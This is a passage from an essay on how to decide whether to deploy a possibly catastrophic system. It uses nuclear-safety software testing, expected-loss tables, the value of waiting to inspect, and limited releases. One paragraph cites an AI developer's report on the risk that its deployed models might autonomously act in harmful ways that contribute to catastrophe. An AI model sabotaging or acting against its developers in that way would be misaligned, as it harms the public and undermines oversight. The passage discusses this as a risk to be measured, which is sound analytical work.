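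A model of the whole plant typically uses a best estimate, which ONR defines as a figure with 50% confidence, but inspectors want 95–99% confidence when they judge whether the software is good enough. Showing that the failure rate is no worse than one in 10,000 takes about 7,000 tests without a failure at 50% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%. ONR also treats one in 10,000 as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, so a longer test would not help an operator who wants to claim a lower one.

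This division makes sense for a plant with many parts. The stricter test keeps bad parts out, but entering every part in the model at its 95% or 99% bound would make the total far too high. The 50% figure is slightly low for the model's purpose. After 7,000 clean tests, someone who started with a uniform prior would put the probability of failure on the next test about 40% higher than one in 10,000. A decision about one final catastrophe has no other parts over which such errors could average out, and the mean is the figure that matters.

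### Weighing the loss against the benefit

Let a successful deployment be worth 1, and let a catastrophe be L times as bad as a success is good. If the predictive probability of catastrophe is P, going ahead is better on average than doing nothing when

$$P \times L < 1-P, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L < \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The same 2,995 clean runs lead to very different answers:

| Figure used for P | Going ahead is worthwhile if a catastrophe is less than |
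|---|---|
| 5.1%, the worst case for the bare 95% claim | 19 times as bad as a success is good |
| 0.1%, the bound treated as the risk | 1,000 times as bad |
| 0.033%, from a uniform prior | 3,000 times as bad |
| 1 in 9 million, with half the prior on "impossible" | 9 million times as bad |

The 95% doesn't appear in this comparison. Suppose a deployment would save 10,000 lives if it succeeded and kill 8 billion people if it failed. Counting only lives, the catastrophe is 800,000 times as bad as a success is good. Only the person who began with half her credence on the catastrophe being impossible should go ahead, and the clean runs can't show that she was right to begin there. Kent's test for colliders, which treats the bound as the true risk, would also rule out this deployment. If the worst outcome were a wrecked machine worth 100 times the profit, everybody except the strictest pessimist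 would go ahead, and 95% confidence would be more than enough.

Doing nothing may carry a risk too. If the new system would replace one that has a 0.002 chance of causing the same catastrophe, the developer should compare the two risks, much as the NRC considers the change in risk. A predictive probability of 0.00033 would then be a strong argument for going ahead, however terrible the catastrophe. Using the 5.1% ceiling instead would favor keeping the old system, but that comparison would be unreasonable because it applies the worst case to the new system and an ordinary estimate to the old one.

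AI developers have often stated their conclusions about catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report on sabotage risk published in October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its deployed models would act on their own in harmful ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. That wording honestly reflects how little anyone can measure, but "very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, which would support opposite decisions if the catastrophe were 100,000 times as bad as the benefit was good. The sampled bounds that Levy and Perl propose for certifying AI systems would avoid this vagueness, but a regulator would still have to turn a coverage into a credence and decide how closely the samples resemble real use.

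### When waiting is worth more

Even if going ahead is better than never doing so, it may be worse than going ahead later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a developer deciding whether to build on wild land. If she builds now, she can't restore the land if its value as wilderness turns out to be high, but if she waits, she can still build next year. If she expects to learn more in the meantime, she should count the loss of that choice against building now, even if she cares only about average results.

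The effect can be large. Suppose a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a success is good. The developer has 99% credence that her system has no dangerous mechanism. If it has one, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so her predictive probability is 0.0005. An inspection lasting a year would find out for certain whether the mechanism is there, and the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit:

| Choice | Average value, if a success now is worth 1 |
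|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.50 |
| Wait, inspect, and deploy only if the system is sound | 0.89 |
| Wait without learning anything, then deploy | 0.40 |

The benefit of deploying now exceeds the expected loss, but waiting for the inspection is much better, and would remain so unless the delay removed almost half the benefit. Waiting only wastes time if the inspection is uninformative. For example, another million simulated runs would not help if the developer's doubt is about a mechanism that the simulator leaves out.

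Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on the choice remaining available. A developer who waits may find that a competitor has deployed a worse system. Patients may die before a new treatment reaches them, and an asteroid may hit before a safer mission is ready. When delay also causes irreversible losses, there is no general reason to prefer it, and the developer has to compare what she could lose by waiting with what she could learn.

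It often helps to divide a project at the point where the catastrophe becomes possible. The inspectorate let construction of Sizewell B continue while it assessed the protection system, and reserved its veto for fuel loading. An unfuelled reactor can't melt down, so the public was not at risk during the assessment, although a refusal would have cost the operator money. ONR still follows this order. It suggests running a reactor's most important computer-based safety systems on site for perhaps 12 months before the plant begins work with radioactive material, using real plant signals where reasonably practicable.

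### What a limited release can reveal

A developer who can't inspect the system fully may still be able to release it to a few users first. Whether this provides useful evidence depends on how a dangerous flaw would show itself. Suppose she has 1% credence in a flaw that would give a full release a 10% chance of catastrophe, which adds 0.001 to the risk. During the limited release, the same flaw might cause a small fault that people could notice and repair. If they see no fault, the remaining risk is:

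| Chance that the flaw would have shown itself | Credence in the flaw after no fault | Risk it adds to the full release |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.0009 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.001 |

The size of the limited release affects only the first column. If the flaw causes a small fault in one session out of 10,000, about 23,000 independent sessions give a 90% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the flaw appears only when millions of people use the system at once, the developer learns nothing about it from a small group of users, however long she watches them.

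A driverless-car company can learn a lot from a limited release because its cars will have minor collisions long before they have many fatal ones, and people can still correct the fault after a fatal crash. A developer who fears a catastrophe after which no one could correct the fault can learn this way only if milder failures come first and share a cause with it.
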